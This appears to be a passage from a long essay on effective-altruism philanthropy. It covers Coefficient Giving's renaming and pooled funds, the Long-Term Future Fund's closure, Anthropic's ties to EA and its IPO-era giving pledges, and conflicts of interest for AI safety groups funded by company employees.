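"Open" also implied a transparency that staff had cut back. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of people it had just hired. Bajekal said these practices had not scaled well. The new website reduced transparency further by replacing the shared grants database with a page of featured grants for each fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest, had to estimate Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending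 on AI safety by adding up the public grants of two funds, and its compiler didn't know the total of the unpublished grants.

An agency came up with the new name. A coefficient multiplies what it is paired with, "co" suggests collaboration, and "efficient" refers to cost-effectiveness. Several EA Forum readers found the name clunky, and one distrusted any name that needs so much explaining. Others replied that a funder trying to attract multimillionaires only needs a name that people remember and don't confuse with another name.

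### How the funds work

The main practical change was turning programmes from internal divisions into multi-donor funds. In each fund, several donors pool their money and one expert team grants it within a single cause area. Donors who want to approve each grant can ask for a custom list instead. Coefficient Giving invites enquiries from people who expect to give over $250,000 a year. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025.

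The model was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which started in 2024. Lead poisoning contributes to around a million deaths a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what goes to malaria or tuberculosis. The problem also looked tractable. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. A donor who had independently settled on lead suggested a pooled fund, and twelve partners eventually committed over $125 million. One was Anna McKelvey, who gives with her husband, a co-founder of Square. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), she said that pooling saves the couple from competing for expert staff and duplicating their work.

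The fund's history also shows the harm in having so few funders. Open Philanthropy identified lead as a possible focus in 2019 but waited, partly for better data. Tuna regrets the delay because the damage lead does to children is irreversible.

Pooled funds can create a conflict between donors' preferences and staff's judgement about how to divide money between causes. Staff try to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar in each fund does about the same amount of good, but a donor who supports only one fund can upset that balance. Suppose staff think a $1 billion budget from Good Ventures should go 60% to health and 40% to AI, and other donors then add $200 million for health alone. If Good Ventures keeps to its plan, health gets $800 million, or two-thirds of the total. Good Ventures could restore the 60:40 split by moving $80 million of its own money from health to AI, but the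 new donations would then increase health funding by only $120 million. Staff told Forum readers that they were comfortable with some drift from the split they would think best. The drift has probably favoured health, since outside donors had given most of their first $300 million or so to global health causes.

The reorganisation changed less for EA groups than it may have seemed. Staff split the old GCR field-building programme between two funds. Work focused on AI went to the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, while EA community work with a GCR focus and projects spanning several risks went to the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The team kept the same members, structure and tasks. A third fund, Effective Giving and Careers, supports EA-style groups concerned with global health and wellbeing.

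### What Good Ventures would not fund

Good Ventures' preferences had already shifted spending away from what staff would have chosen. In 2024 it withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and said that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He said staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, for example, but Good Ventures would not fund it. A Forum commenter also listed wild animal welfare and all work on invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, as areas it would not fund.

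Many readers suspected that Good Ventures was protecting its reputation. Moskovitz gave a broader explanation in the thread, saying that every cause took some of his limited energy, which he found harder to give to causes he lacked conviction about. He wasn't yet persuaded that money should go to insects rather than chickens, cows or pigs, and would have preferred a donor who felt strongly about insects to take over.

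Few such donors existed, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, blamed Open Philanthropy for that. He said it had declined to fund his attempts to attract more funders, including Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from pursuing them. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He said the arrival of FTX had made him feel that EA was gaining multiple funders, and that he had become fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

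The exits help explain the renaming. Berger wrote at the time that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for GCR work, and that Good Ventures' decision had sped up his plans to advise other philanthropists. In his interview with Vox, *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), he said the change only delivered on the organisation's original goal and wasn't meant to solve a problem. Both explanations can be true, but the 2024 exits made that goal much more urgent.

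Good Ventures partly reversed the decision. In an update on 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would again consider, case by case, grants on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy work and some macrostrategy. The update didn't mention invertebrates or wild animals. Staff played down its importance because they now had other donors to approach.

### Whether it was a step away from EA

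On the Forum, staff answered "Nope" to the question of whether the relationship with EA had changed, and said they would keep funding organisations such as CEA. But the words "effective altruism" don't appear in Berger's essay, Bajekal's account of the name or the press release from Coefficient Giving (2025), so only readers who already followed EA were likely to see the reassurance. In the Associated Press interview that the Chronicle of Philanthropy carried, Tuna said that most of the funding partners are not part of the EA community, and a funder trying to recruit such people has a reason not to emphasise EA.

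Vox still described Coefficient Giving as "inescapably associated with" effective altruism (EA). In September 2026, Smith (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation's links to EA had put it years ahead on AI safety but had also made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overblown. Berger told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage", but he endorsed the goal of using reason and evidence to help others and pointed out that his organisation funds much of EA's infrastructure.

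The grants support the denial. The Effective Giving and Careers fund's 2026 budget was nearly three times its 2025 budget. Its grantees include Probably Good, the careers organisation that people in the 80,000 Hours thread hoped would serve those not working on AI. The old name didn't refer to EA either. Coefficient Giving seems to have distanced its public image from EA while funding more of the movement's work.

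### The money

Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that total giving rose by over 50% in 2025. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giving | Roughly $670 million (inferred) | Over $1 billion | About $2 billion expected |
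| From donors other than Good Ventures | Over $100 million | Over $200 million | No figure yet |
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

On these figures, AI's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025, and may approach half in 2026. The $2 billion estimate Smith reported looks low, because AI and a single commitment to GiveWell would use all of it. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money in 2025. That is progress, but the fraction may not rise much because Good Ventures' own spending is growing so fast.

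AI giving grew faster than even Berger expected. In March 2026 he wrote that it might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to it, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Faster decisions make sense if AGI is close, but they leave fewer chances to catch a mistake. Coefficient Giving has also lost researchers who might have questioned its overall direction, including those in the disbanded teams.

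Global health spending rose just as abruptly. In December 2025 the organisation set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of the giving it then planned. GiveWell had not expected the support to continue past 2025. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes the renewal partly to a change in how Coefficient Giving converts between GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates and its own. The two organisations use different units, and Coefficient Giving's estimates tend to be more generous. When both assessed a new set of grants, their estimates were close for GiveWell's grants but differed by a factor of about three for Coefficient Giving's, which include riskier bets on policy and research. Staff gave both organisations' views equal weight and raised the adjustment between the two scales from 1.18 to 1.6.

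They also place 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, and had raised their estimate of the health share of GiveWell's benefits from 50% to 77%. The combined effect is:

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × [(0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) ÷ (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.44

GiveWell's programmes therefore looked 44% better than before, although they had not changed. This supports the staff's warning against taking such estimates literally.

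Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge, made mainly because Coefficient Giving expected much more money later from Good Ventures and other funders. Coefficient Giving said that much of this money depended on the value of "extremely volatile assets". It also halved its bar for health grants. Under the old bar, each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The new bar lowers that amount to $1,000, equivalent to saving a year of healthy life for every $100 spent.

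In a Forum post, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the manager of a smaller health fund took those volatile assets to mean AI wealth, and argued that the grant was excellent but left power in EA more concentrated. The manager stands to benefit if donors look elsewhere, but GiveWell's figures support the point. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants for the whole year to approach or exceed $1 billion, about the size of this one commitment. Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, but for now its surge in giving has increased that dependence. The bet will succeed only if other donors take over.

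### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in the second half of 2026, so smaller donors lost a familiar option. The fund was part of EA Funds, a CEA project, and since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Many new AI safety projects got their first funding from it.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons. Larger funders had moved into AI safety, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited him, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and he found that this increasingly limited what he would consider. The managers retired the name because they thought the fund's record reflected their own judgement, which a new team could not inherit.

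Parikh also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thought AI safety needed people who notice neglected ideas and act on them, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that skill. In May, Coefficient Giving's staff had argued nearly the opposite in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder was puzzled, and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the slow part is working out which organisations are missing and finding people to found them. That reply narrows the disagreement, since both sides want people who can identify what is missing.

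The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round that Habryka started. Moskovitz is one of its funders, two years after he and Habryka argued about Lightspeed Grants. The rest, about $1 million, went to a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. According to its launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin and will typically make grants below $150,000. It will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI. The old fund covered longtermist work broadly, although most of its recent grants concerned AI.

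Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy for its advice on catastrophic risks. Longview's fund is closing too. Giving What We Can wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it had approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026 and found only one ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It won't decide whether to recommend the Transformative AI Fund until it has evaluated the new team's grants in early 2027.

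## Anthropic's fortunes and the distance from the EA name

In March 2025, eight months before Open Philanthropy changed its name, a WIRED article quoted two people at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, giving vague answers about their links to EA. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she wasn't the expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

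A popular EA Forum post replied that it was dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties, and listed the ties. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of income, and Askell was the 67th. Dario had also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors in Anthropic.

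The post also named three members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: Robinson of CEA; a former managing director of GiveWell; and the head of a charity that GiveWell has long funded. That tie matters more than old friendships do because the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing.

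An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that they identify as an EA and know many colleagues who do. The employee considered the company far closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but much less close than an actual EA organisation. They thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but added that a journalist looking for a damaging line can make anyone look bad. Another commenter argued that Askell can't be trying very hard to hide her pledge, since she displays it on her own website.

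Critics objected most to the phrase "not the expert", and one quoted a 2017 wedding page on which the couple said they were excited about effective altruism. Several people thought quoting the page was unfairly personal. One of them had seen candidates turn down leadership jobs in EA because they didn't want Forum users criticising their personal lives. Others replied that people who run a leading AI company should expect closer scrutiny than an ordinary colleague.

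Much of this argument comes from conflating EA's ideas, its community and its name. A person can share the ideas, belong to the community or use the name without doing the others. Daniela Amodei knows best whether she identifies with the name. But the pledges and the trust concern the ideas and the community, which WIRED's readers would have wanted to know about. Her answer was probably accurate about her identity and misleading about the company. She could have avoided the problem by saying that she used to be closer to EA and explaining what had changed.

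### "EA-adjacent"

Anthropic is the most prominent example of a common tendency to keep a distance from the EA name. Many people who came to AI safety through EA now call themselves "EA-adjacent" or say only that they work on AI safety, and some local and university groups have also changed their names.

The evidence for this trend is mostly anecdotal. An essay that the Forum's staff reposted in 2025 described a retreat of about 25 people, run by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four of them were vegetarian or vegan, where the author would have expected about 70%, and a talk on earning to give drew puzzled questions from people new to the idea. The author labels the story as fictionalised, so it illustrates an impression and can't show how common such groups are.

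FTX is the usual explanation for this distance from the EA name. People fear that a link to EA will damage their project, although another Forum essay argued that they overestimate how much outsiders blame them, because EA was so central to their own lives. Some commenters had instead left because they felt that EA's leaders had let them down, whether over Bankman-Fried or earlier complaints.

Others want to look impartial. One commenter compared them to a baseball fan who predicts that the Yankees will win the World Series, and who would be more credible if people didn't know he wore a Yankees cap. Disagreement with other EAs also plays a part, particularly at Anthropic. Many EAs doubt that anyone should be building AGI yet, and someone who builds it for a living may not want a label that outsiders associate with that view. Some people in Britain avoided the label well before FTX collapsed,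 because they thought of EA as a question to work on rather than an identity. One commenter was unsure of their own motive, and suspected that "strategic" was sometimes a flattering word for worrying about status.

A PauseAI organiser keeps a distance from EA for nearly the opposite reason to Anthropic's staff. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems and wants its membership to include people who don't share EA's principles. The organiser also finds much of EA hostile to advocacy and too close to the AI industry. But the organiser endorses those principles and explains the connection to anyone who asks, so dropping the EA name doesn't require hiding a history with the movement.

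The retreat story acknowledges that distance has benefits. AI safety organisations founded by EAs have been gaining better recruits, more connections and more influence, partly because they have moderated how they talk. The worry is that they will forget why they wanted influence. The story mentions people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about human extinction. A commenter described how an organisation could drift in the same way. It hires outsiders for their expertise, they shift its culture slightly, and the staff most focused on extinction risk leave. After a few rounds of this, the organisation has enough influence to reduce that risk but no longer aims to. Koehler argues for an explicitly moral community partly because of the same danger.

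How much credibility an organisation gains by avoiding the EA label depends on whether its audience would otherwise hold EA against it and whether that audience learns of the connection anyway. A policy institute with staff from many backgrounds may describe itself more accurately without the label. Anthropic had less to gain, because its ties were already on public record. As the company prepared to list its shares, AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) told general readers that many of its founders and staff had close ties to EA. Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that some of the newly rich employees were effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". Evasive answers help that kind of critic by making an ordinary connection look like a secret.

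### What the pledges are worth

The Forum post had mentioned in passing that Anthropic's co-founders had apparently promised to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei set out the promise in an essay in January 2026, in which he warned of a concentration of wealth that would "break society". Two months later Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put a figure on it, using a company valuation of $380 billion and an estimate by Forbes that each co-founder held about 1.8%:

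- One stake: 1.8% × $380 billion ≈ $6.8 billion
- One gift: 80% × $6.8 billion ≈ $5.5 billion
- Seven gifts: 7 × $5.5 billion ≈ $38 billion

Both inputs are now out of date. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The offering has since closed and, together with a private placement, raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

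The founders' stakes are smaller than Forbes estimated, so using $1.5 trillion in the earlier calculation gives a figure that is too high, $151 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found from the prospectus that the seven hold about 1.69 billion shares in total, roughly 1.4% of the company each. At $83 a share, 80% of those shares would be worth $112 billion, or $16 billion per founder. At $87.64, they would be worth about $118 billion. Neither total accounts for any shares the founders sold in the offering.

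Under a separate scheme, employees can pledge stock to charity and Anthropic adds shares of its own, three for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. About half the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would match this with $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

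In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a third source, a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline.

| Source | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | $112 billion | $118 billion |
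| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 5.0% | $70 billion | $74 billion |
| Company match | 0.56 billion | 3.3% | $46 billion | $49 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24 billion | 1.4% | $20 billion | $21 billion |
| Total | 3.0 billion | 17.7% | About $249 billion | About $263 billion |

(The rows for employees and the match convert TechCrunch's estimates, made at $95 a share, into numbers of shares.)

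The total is close to the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic says will go to the public good, as reported in the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Headlines differ so much because they report different parts of this total. TechCrunch's $156 billion leaves out the co-founders, while the $112 billion in other reports counts only them.

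### From pledges to gifts

These are values of stock, and forecasting actual giving requires several more assumptions. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, the total would be $37 billion annually. Berger told Smith in September that this would equal the annual giving of four or five Gates Foundations, though still less than 10% of all American giving. He said he had "basically no idea" how much of it might come through Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves. He also rejected the suggestion that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation".

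His uncertainty is reasonable. The money reaching a cause each year is roughly:

value pledged × fraction of the pledge kept × fraction spent each year × share going to that cause

The amount the co-founders alone could give to the causes EA favours varies fortyfold, depending on assumptions none of which is far-fetched. If the stock holds at $83, and they keep their promises in full, spend 10% of the money a year and give half of that spending to those causes, the causes get $5.6 billion a year. If the stock halves, and they honour only half of their promises, spend 5% a year and give a tenth of that spending to those causes, the figure is $140 million.

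In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) reported that the prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable and doesn't specify when they will give or to whom. But the founders have one less reason than most to keep their shares. A special share gives the seven of them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how that share votes. The prospectus's list of co-founders omits Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the start and wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", so its account of the pledges doesn't cover his plans.

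David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through because there is not much else to do with so much money. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of EA, also mostly trusts them. The historian Benjamin Soskis was more cautious in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). He thought the sense of danger around AI should make these donors hurry, but said few technology executives had ever "managed to empty the safe".

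Little of the stock can move before spring 2027. Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the offering, and the co-founders up to a year, although they can release some shares earlier. Many donors will then use donor-advised funds, which hold money already given to charity while the donor decides which grants to recommend. These funds don't have to pay out money each year, so a gift can count as charitable for tax purposes years before any charity spends it. Dario Amodei already has 4.6 million shares in such funds, worth about $380 million at the offering price.

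EA causes may also get less than people in EA hope. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example is workers displaced by AI. The company has separately promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, with the first payments going to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar local services. The US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would donate to the government's savings accounts for children. Few of these would rank highly on the test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. But this is a small, early sample, mostly of the company's own giving, and its employees may choose differently. Nearly 30 of them registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab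 combined.

### Giving before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that smaller donors should give sooner. If much richer donors will soon fund the same charities, the best opportunities will be funded first and each later dollar will do less good. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a field's budget, and new donors raise that budget from $300 million to $900 million, a dollar given before the increase does three times as much good as one given after it.

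The argument works best where early money prepares a charity to use more. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones. It raised investment this year to build a supply of phones at about $15 each, so it can grow quickly if donations jump. The argument is weaker where a charity hires staff expecting gifts that may never come, as some did with FTX's promises. Kaufman noted that employees earned this stock legitimately, unlike FTX's money, so nobody should be able to claw back grants they have already paid, even if the AI market crashes. Grants they have only promised are still at risk.

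A donor who accepts Kaufman's reasoning might also look for causes that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund. Transformer expected little of the money to go to groups critical of building AGI, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If that is right, outside donations to these groups will stay about as valuable as they are now.

Some kinds of charitable work can absorb the money more easily than others. Cash transfers can grow almost as fast as GiveDirectly can reach people, but AI safety is already shorter of people who can find and start good projects than it is of money, as the dispute among its grantmakers showed. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't follow from simply having it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects quite a bit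 of new support for animal advocacy and a large role for mid-sized donors. That would help a field that Good Ventures has partly left. Several thousand employees with moderate fortunes could also make EA less dependent on one funder, which seven billionaires might not.

### Judging the donors' employer

Donations from Anthropic employees can create a conflict of interest for AI safety groups that malaria charities don't face, because part of the safety groups' job is to assess Anthropic. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The new version calls for outside bodies to review companies' safety claims and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, observed that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the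 nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Some groups have rules for this, which vary widely. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it is even stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer also has a stake, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

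A commenter on the 2025 Forum post thought the conflict went beyond direct grants. If EAs believe that their allies hold vast wealth in one company, they may criticise it less, attack its rivals more or shade policy proposals in its favour, even if no donor asks them to. The commenter wouldn't treat EA as a credible judge of cryptocurrency or of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, but pointed out that EA doesn't claim expertise in either, whereas it does in AI policy. Outsiders could reasonably ask EA groups to prove their independence, and OpenAI would have good reason to encourage them.

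Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also EAs, which counts against the strongest version of this worry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. But her case also shows how the conflict could affect funding without anyone changing their mind. If donors fund only the people they already agree with, over several years the critics will have fewer staff and less research than the groups that Anthropic's employees like.

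Some partial remedies exist. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, though the nonprofit still gains when the shares rise. A pooled fund can put an independent grantmaker between donors and recipients, so that no employee can punish a group for a critical report. This works less well if most of the fund's donors hold the same stock, because everyone involved knows their budgets depend on that company's share price.
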